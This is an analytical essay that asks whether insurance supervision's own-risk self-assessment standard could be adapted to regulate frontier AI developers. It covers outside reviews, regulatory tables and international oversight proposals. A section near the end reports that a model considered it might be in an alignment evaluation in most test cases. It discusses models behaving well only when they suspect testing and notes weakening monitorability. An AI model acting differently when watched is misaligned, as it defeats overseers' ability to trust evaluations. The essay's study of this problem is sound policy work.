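Outsiders have examined parts of these assessments. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's small sample and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

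METR reached that view even after accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and explained how they differed. Few ORSAs receive such a public critique. But METR could not require Anthropic to change its conclusion, and a critique of one section is much narrower than a review of the company's whole approach to risk.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not used that power when The Next Web wrote about the August report. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may well spot errors, but its review is not independent in any ordinary sense because Anthropic trained it.

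Government testing depends on access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The system card for Mythos 5.2, however, has a section on testing by the Institute, which Mowshowitz covers in his commentary.

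### The duties beside Principle 16

The table omits New York because the duties it imposes largely follow California's, although its Department of Financial Services may add to them through rules.

| Element | Principle 16 | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | All reasonably foreseeable material risks, including six that every ORSA must cover | Four risks always, plus a search for others | Catastrophic risks within the legal definition | Severe risks |
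| Stated risk limits | Risk appetite statement and detailed limits, set by the insurer | Risk tiers and acceptance criteria, set by the company | Published thresholds, set by the company | Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by the company |
| Board responsibility | Board and senior management are responsible for the ORSA | A board committee or suitable independent body oversees risk | Internal governance, with no specific duty on the board | Internal accountability, with no specific duty on the board |
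| Forward look | Finances over a longer period than capital rules cover | Estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | No required forecast | No required forecast |
| Independent review | Recommended for the ORSA; ComFrame requires it for the largest groups' ERM frameworks | Outside tests of most models | Disclosure of any outside role, but no duty to have one | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" |
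| Power to demand changes | Supervisor must require improvements where necessary | Commission can require safeguards or withdrawal | No power to order a new assessment; Attorney General can seek penalties | None |
| Outside assessment of the authority | IMF, World Bank and IAIS | No international equivalent | No international equivalent | No authority to assess |

The last row shows the clearest gap. No international body checks the AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services the way the IMF checks insurance supervisors. Outsiders can read what companies publish, but they cannot easily tell whether officials ask good questions about what companies keep confidential.

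The requirements are least consistent on independent review. Outside testers can establish what a model does in a set of experiments. METR criticized a different step in the February report, the reasoning from evidence to a conclusion about risk. California does not require anyone outside the company to check that step. The EU Code includes a role for internal or external assurance, but its firmest requirement for outside involvement is model testing.

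The EU Code requires companies to estimate when a more dangerous model might arrive. They don't have to assess, as they would in an ORSA, whether their security, staff and safeguards will be ready for it.

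## Would the insurance model work for frontier AI?

Most of Principle 16 would make sense for frontier AI developers. But an insurer's self-assessment supplements a capital requirement, and AI has nothing comparable to limit the damage when an assessment is wrong. An AI version would therefore need governments to set outer limits on risk, and much more checking by people outside the company. Some researchers would go further and tie the rules to trade, inspections or licences, and some politicians want to ban the most dangerous systems.

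### Proposals that borrow from finance

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would oversee the developers. The organization would check that each country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Other countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.

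Insurance supervision has a similar structure, since the IMF grades the supervisor and the supervisor reviews the ORSA. But Trager and colleagues based their design on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. FATF assessors look at both a country's laws and whether its authorities achieve eleven defined outcomes, much as an IMF assessor looks for both an ORSA law and evidence that the supervisor reads the ORSAs.

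The FATF is also a precedent for the Advanced AI Governance Organization, one of four institutions described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). This organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The monitoring the paper considers ranges in intrusiveness from self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, to inspections of large data centres. The FATF's checks on governments fall in between. On that scale, the IAIS peer review would be close to self-reporting, and an IMF assessment would be close to the FATF's checks.

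Some newer proposals borrow from other parts of finance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) designs AI counterparts to six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States lead a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the US securities regulator supervises. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a body would oversee companies directly, as an insurance supervisor does, so someone else would still have to check how well it did its job.

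Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such precedents. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* describes research from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative arguing that AI safety can build on risk standards from aviation, energy and finance. A UN University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), argues that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" and that a UN body should focus on building consensus instead of technical regulation.

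None of these proposals is modeled mainly on the IAIS. Principle 16 could still be useful to them, because an international body that certifies regulators needs a text specifying what those regulators must require. Trager and colleagues sketch some licensing rules but leave the minimum standards for countries to agree on later.

### Rewording the standards

The table shows how six standards from Principle 16 and one from ComFrame might read for AI developers. The wording is invented. As in insurance, each standard requires the supervisor to impose a duty on the company.

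| Standard | Possible wording for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1, identifying risks | The supervisor requires the developer to identify all reasonably foreseeable ways its models could contribute to severe harm, including when only its own staff use them, and how these risks depend on one another | Yes |
| 16.4, risk appetite | The supervisor requires the developer to state how much of each severe risk it will accept, within limits the supervisor sets, and to translate this into rules for staff | Needs change, because insurers choose their own level |
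| 16.10, self-assessment | The supervisor requires the developer to assess its risks and safeguards regularly, and before any major increase in a model's abilities, users or access | Needs change, because models change faster than insurers |
| 16.11, responsibility | The supervisor requires the board and senior management to be responsible for the assessment | Yes |
| 16.14, looking ahead | The supervisor requires the developer to project its models' abilities and its own safeguards beyond the next release, and to test whether the safeguards would still be adequate | Needs change, and the capital projection has no counterpart |
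| 16.16, supervisory review | The supervisor reviews the assessment and, where necessary, requires stronger safeguards or the delay or withdrawal of a model | Yes, if the law gives the supervisor these powers |
| CF 16.2.c, independent review | The supervisor requires the most capable developers to have outsiders review their whole risk framework at least once a year | Needs change, because IAIGs have three years and may use employees |

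Standard 16.1 carries over easily to AI, where the links between risks also matter. Suppose a developer's security team thinks the theft of its best model would probably do little harm, because the model refuses to help with weapons. Its weapons team thinks misuse is unlikely, because the company monitors how customers use the model. A thief could remove the refusals and run the model where nobody is monitoring it, so the two risks together are worse than either team believes.

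The board's duty would need hardly any rewording to apply to frontier AI companies. An insurance supervisor can ask directors to name a decision that their risk appetite changed, and an AI supervisor could similarly ask which launches the board had delayed or restricted because of a risk assessment. If there were none, the supervisor would have to find out whether the company had been careful from the start or the board was approving whatever it received.

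The timing of assessments would have to change much more. Many insurers do an ORSA once a year, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and announced its successor in November. An annual assessment could miss a model entirely, and one tied only to public launches would miss internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2. The reworded standard therefore also requires an assessment when a model gains new abilities or access, whether or not the public can use it.

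The forward look in 16.14 may be the most useful part to copy. Suppose a developer's AI agents take 2 million actions a day, and a monitoring system flags 0.4% of them, or 8,000, for people to check. The staff can check 10,000 a day, so the safeguard works today. Next year the developer expects four times as many actions, which would produce 32,000 flags a day, but it plans to have enough staff to check only 15,000. More than half the flagged actions would then go unchecked.

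A test of the current model would not reveal this. With the projection, the board could hire more people or hold growth to 3.75 million actions a day, slightly less than double today's number. It could also set the monitoring system to flag half as many actions, but that would still leave 16,000 flagged, and some of those it no longer flagged might be dangerous. The coastal insurer faced much the same choices when its business plan outgrew its capital.

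### A higher tier

ComFrame applies to insurance groups that are large and do business abroad. Foreign business would be a poor test for AI, because almost any model offered online has users abroad. A model's abilities and the number of people who depend on it matter more.

Simple thresholds also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 computing operations as an example of a licensing threshold. The threshold in California's law is now a hundred times that. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million four years later, so a tier based on spending would miss models as capable as those it originally covered.

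*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points to a further problem seen in banking, where fixed thresholds encourage firms to arrange their business to stay below them. An AI supervisor would need the same discretion as an insurance supervisor to bring such firms under supervision, and should review its decisions every few months instead of every three years.

For IAIGs, ComFrame turns several optional or occasional duties into permanent ones. The AI equivalent could always require an outside review, a reverse stress test and a recovery plan from the most capable developers. In the reverse stress test, a developer might start from the theft of its best model and work back to the failures that could allow it. The recovery plan would set out who can order a model's withdrawal, how long the withdrawal would take, and what would happen to hospitals or power companies that relied on the model. A smaller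 developer might do only the basic assessment.

### Nothing like capital

Supervisors can compare an insurer's capital with a requirement, and that capital also absorbs losses, including those nobody foresaw. If the coastal insurer never considered a second storm, its capital could still pay for at least part of the damage. An AI developer that overlooks a way to misuse its model has no equivalent protection, because it might be able to compensate victims but cannot recall a released pathogen or a stolen model.

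One reply is that Principle 16 exists largely because capital formulas leave out some risks, so insurance supervisors already review judgements they cannot reduce to a ratio. This shows that self-assessment can be useful without a common measure, but not that it is enough. When an insurance supervisor misreads an ORSA, the insurer must still meet its capital requirement. AI supervisors would need some other backstop, such as a rule against releasing models with certain abilities unless particular safeguards are in place.

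*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a public index for the whole AI sector. It would work like the measure bank regulators use to judge whether lending has grown unusually fast compared with the economy. The coordinating authority would have to respond to the index in public but could decide how much to tighten the rules. The index might help the authority decide when every developer should be more careful, but it would not show whether a particular developer's safeguards were good enough.

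Requiring every developer to run the same tests in the same way would come closer to the comparability that the capital ratio offers. Insurance supervisors do something similar when they give several insurers the same stress test. However, common AI tests would help compare only the dangers they covered, and a company could train its models to do well on them.

A related objection is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Insurers have the same difficulty with major earthquakes and rely on risk models instead, but geology barely changes, while developers replace their AI models within months. AI risk has also been studied much less. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the latest international climate assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers.

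Data on smaller incidents could fill part of the gap. Developers already have to report some of these incidents in the EU and California. If authorities pooled the reports, they could learn how often safeguards fail and how failures combine, without waiting for a catastrophe. Developers could then base their scenarios on actual incidents, though the data would not yield a reliable probability of disaster.

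### Who bears the loss

When an insurer fails, its shareholders lose money first, and its policyholders may lose next. An AI catastrophe could mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the AI company.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and is about to launch a model that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Delaying the launch would remove the risk but cost the company $10 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society would be better off with the delay. But the company cannot lose more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. If it considers only its shareholders, it will launch, even if its risk assessment is accurate.

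Trager and colleagues want legislators to impose liability for harm as well as licensing. Liability would help with smaller accidents, but a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

Like AI developers, insurers have limited liability, so a thinly capitalised insurer can take large risks and leave its policyholders with most of the loss. Supervisors respond by setting the minimum capital themselves, and an insurer chooses its risk appetite only above that minimum.

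Current AI rules mostly lack this outer limit, because the EU Code and California's law let developers choose their own thresholds. The reworded standard 16.4 would let the supervisor set a maximum. It should also stop a developer from loosening its thresholds without the supervisor's agreement, at least for the most serious risks. Otherwise, a developer could loosen a threshold after its new model crossed it.

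Setting the maximum risk would be hard, and it would be a political decision as well as a technical one. A government would have to decide how much risk of mass death to accept in return for better medicines or faster growth. AI companies now make that decision, and most of the people at risk have no say in it.

### When the reviewers are rivals

The IAIS can draw reviewers from all over the world, but only a few countries have frontier AI developers, and the two most important, the United States and China, are rivals. Neither government would want reviewers from the other country to see how its leading companies train models.

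The concern has a precedent. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to learn technological secrets. They also point out that the major powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI regulation differ more.

Their answer is to keep the international body away from the companies. National regulators would see the companies' technical secrets, and foreign reviewers would examine only the regulators. IMF assessors already work in a similar way. In Indonesia, they saw examples that did not identify the insurers.

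Someone reviewing an AI regulator could likewise learn a lot without seeing how a model works. She could ask how many specialists the regulator employs, how long it takes to review an assessment, and how often it has made a company change something. But hiding company names would achieve little in a country with three frontier developers, and she would have trouble judging whether the regulator had asked the right technical questions.

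The IAEA has also had to handle secret intelligence from its own members. It let only a few staff see the material, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Countries could also brief the agency's director in private. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help with AI but would not persuade governments to share everything.

Friendly countries could also start without their rivals. They would trust each other more and could agree sooner, but a group without China would leave out some of the most capable developers. Ho and colleagues warn that countries outside such a group may be harder to recruit later.

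*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the gravest risks. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research that compares AI with nuclear technology, notes the lack of an international consensus like the one that followed Hiroshima. Either way, agreeing that a danger exists is much easier than letting a rival check how one's own regulator handles it.

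### Time, access and staff

Insurance supervisors took seventeen years to get from the IAIS's 2007 guidance paper to its peer review of Principle 16. AI developers may release dozens of models in that time. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that smaller groups of countries deal with urgent risks first.

Governments can negotiate quickly when they want to. In autumn 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Much of the material for an AI standard already exists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts also include such frameworks.

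An international text could therefore be ready within a year or two if the main governments wanted one. Principle 16 mostly prescribes a process, so an AI version could stay the same for years while officials updated the technical tests in guidance. Training competent supervisors would take longer, and a treaty would do little to speed that up.

It would also be difficult to find someone to assess the supervisors. The IMF has a permanent staff and nearly every country as a member, and no AI body has that kind of access. The Financial Stability Board already puts pressure on countries over financial standards, and in August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged jurisdictions to support safe and responsible releases of AI models (FSB, 2026). But the Board is considering only what it can do within its financial stability mandate.

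Assessment could start without a body like the IMF, since the IAIS needed only seven experts for its peer review. That would be a modest beginning, because questionnaires can miss a lot.

Some researchers already grade governments from the outside. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries' governance arrangements into five tiers, from S at the top to D. To reach the top tier in one category, a country must have the necessary bodies, rules and money, and have implemented the recommendations from inspections. The study's indicators on AI standards rely on public searches, which can find a law or a certification scheme but can't show whether an official asked a good question about a confidential risk report.

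Many countries have no competent AI supervisor. This matters less than it does in insurance, because most of them have no frontier developer to supervise. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies directly for any country that asked it to, while the country's own courts and officials imposed the penalties. The lack of expertise is more serious in countries with frontier developers, because their regulators must hire from the small group of experts that the companies also want.

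### Models that recognise a test

An insurer may choose a stress test that is too mild, but the test does not affect how severe a storm will be. An AI model, however, may behave differently if it recognises a test. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misalignment.

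A model that considers this possibility may not be sure of it, and may not change its behaviour even if it is. But the figure makes good test results much less informative. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. Normally they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and only the 40 trials in which it doesn't suspect one show how it behaves otherwise. Its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could then be as high as 7%.

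Anthropic wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, as cheema notes. If a model did, its suspicions would be harmless. But someone has to measure whether it does, so an AI version of the self-assessment standard should require developers to estimate how much a model's awareness of a test changes the results. Developers who can't estimate this should treat a clean result as weak evidence.

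Developers can also monitor models in real use, commonly by having a second AI system review the first one's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. AISI notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models have not always behaved as intended, even during one of its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

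An independent tester may see the same good behaviour as the company, so outside review does not solve this problem. An assessment should therefore give more credit to safeguards that don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. For instance, denying a model access to the company's security systems makes them harder for it to disable, whatever it does in tests. Insurers similarly limit their exposure to one bank instead of relying only on a forecast that the bank will survive.

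### Designs with more force

The IAIS cannot punish a country that ignores Principle 16. Trager and colleagues would instead enforce AI standards through market access. Their example is aviation, where the US regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet ICAO standards. In a stricter version of their plan, a country could be certified only if its law banned AI imports from uncertified countries. Enforcement would then happen unless governments made an effort to avoid it.

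This is an advantage over the insurance system, but it works best against countries that depend on foreign markets more than those markets depend on them. A small economy that relied on American AI could hardly refuse to import it. Trager and colleagues also accept that losing a few key markets could set off a wider collapse, and that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

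*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. Chips are easier to track than software, but the import restriction would not be an incentive for a country that makes its own advanced chips.

The FATF relies partly on publicity, putting countries with weak controls on public "black" and "grey" lists. Ho and colleagues note that many countries follow its standards without being full members. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they caution that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

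The IAIS keeps its country results confidential, but an AI body could easily publish a list of countries. Few countries have frontier developers, so an average would do little to hide their individual results. Those countries would probably also have the most influence over which countries were listed.

An international inspectorate could find things that self-assessment would miss. A company that secretly trains a dangerous model will not describe it in a risk report, but inspectors might notice the data centre. Ho and colleagues think large projects are easier to detect because they use so much computing power. Governments would be much more reluctant to agree to inspections than to peer review. Trager and colleagues also doubt that the IAEA's methods would transfer well, partly because the agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and political.

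Licensing would come before any self-assessment. Under one scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, governments would license large AI projects, the companies that train the models and the data centres they use. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company. Insurers need a licence to sell policies, and the ORSA applies to firms that have one, so copying the ORSA without licensing would leave out part of the insurance model.

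A ban would go further still. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law.

The case for a ban is that some risks may be too great for any company to take, however carefully it assesses them. Principle 16 does not address this, because it rests on the assumption that insurers should exist and that customers and the economy can recover when one fails. If superintelligent AI could permanently disempower or kill everyone, a good risk assessment would not replace a decision not to build it. But a ban would also require testing, and officials who could judge the results, because a government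 would need to know which systems had the forbidden traits.

### The case for asking less

Others think developers already have too many duties. President Trump's 2025 order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation often appeal to national competitiveness. A developer that spends three months on an assessment may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not. Small companies could suffer most if they had to write the same reports as large ones.

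The burden of the direct cost depends heavily on how large a company must be before the rules apply. If a thorough assessment programme cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earned $50 billion. This is a good reason to keep the fullest duties for the top tier, as ComFrame does, but it does little to justify exempting the largest developers.

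Delay is the more serious problem, and a government might reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid falling behind. An international standard could reduce this problem if the main competitors followed it, because each would lose less by being careful. If only some of them did, the objection insurers raised against ComFrame would be stronger for AI, since an AI company can serve foreign customers online without opening a local subsidiary.

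One demanding standard may also be cheaper for developers than several different ones. A company that operates in the EU, California and New York already has to follow three sets of rules, and more states are considering their own. If regulators in these places accepted the same assessment, as EU insurance supervisors can accept a single ORSA for a whole group, the company could spend less on paperwork even if the assessment became stricter.
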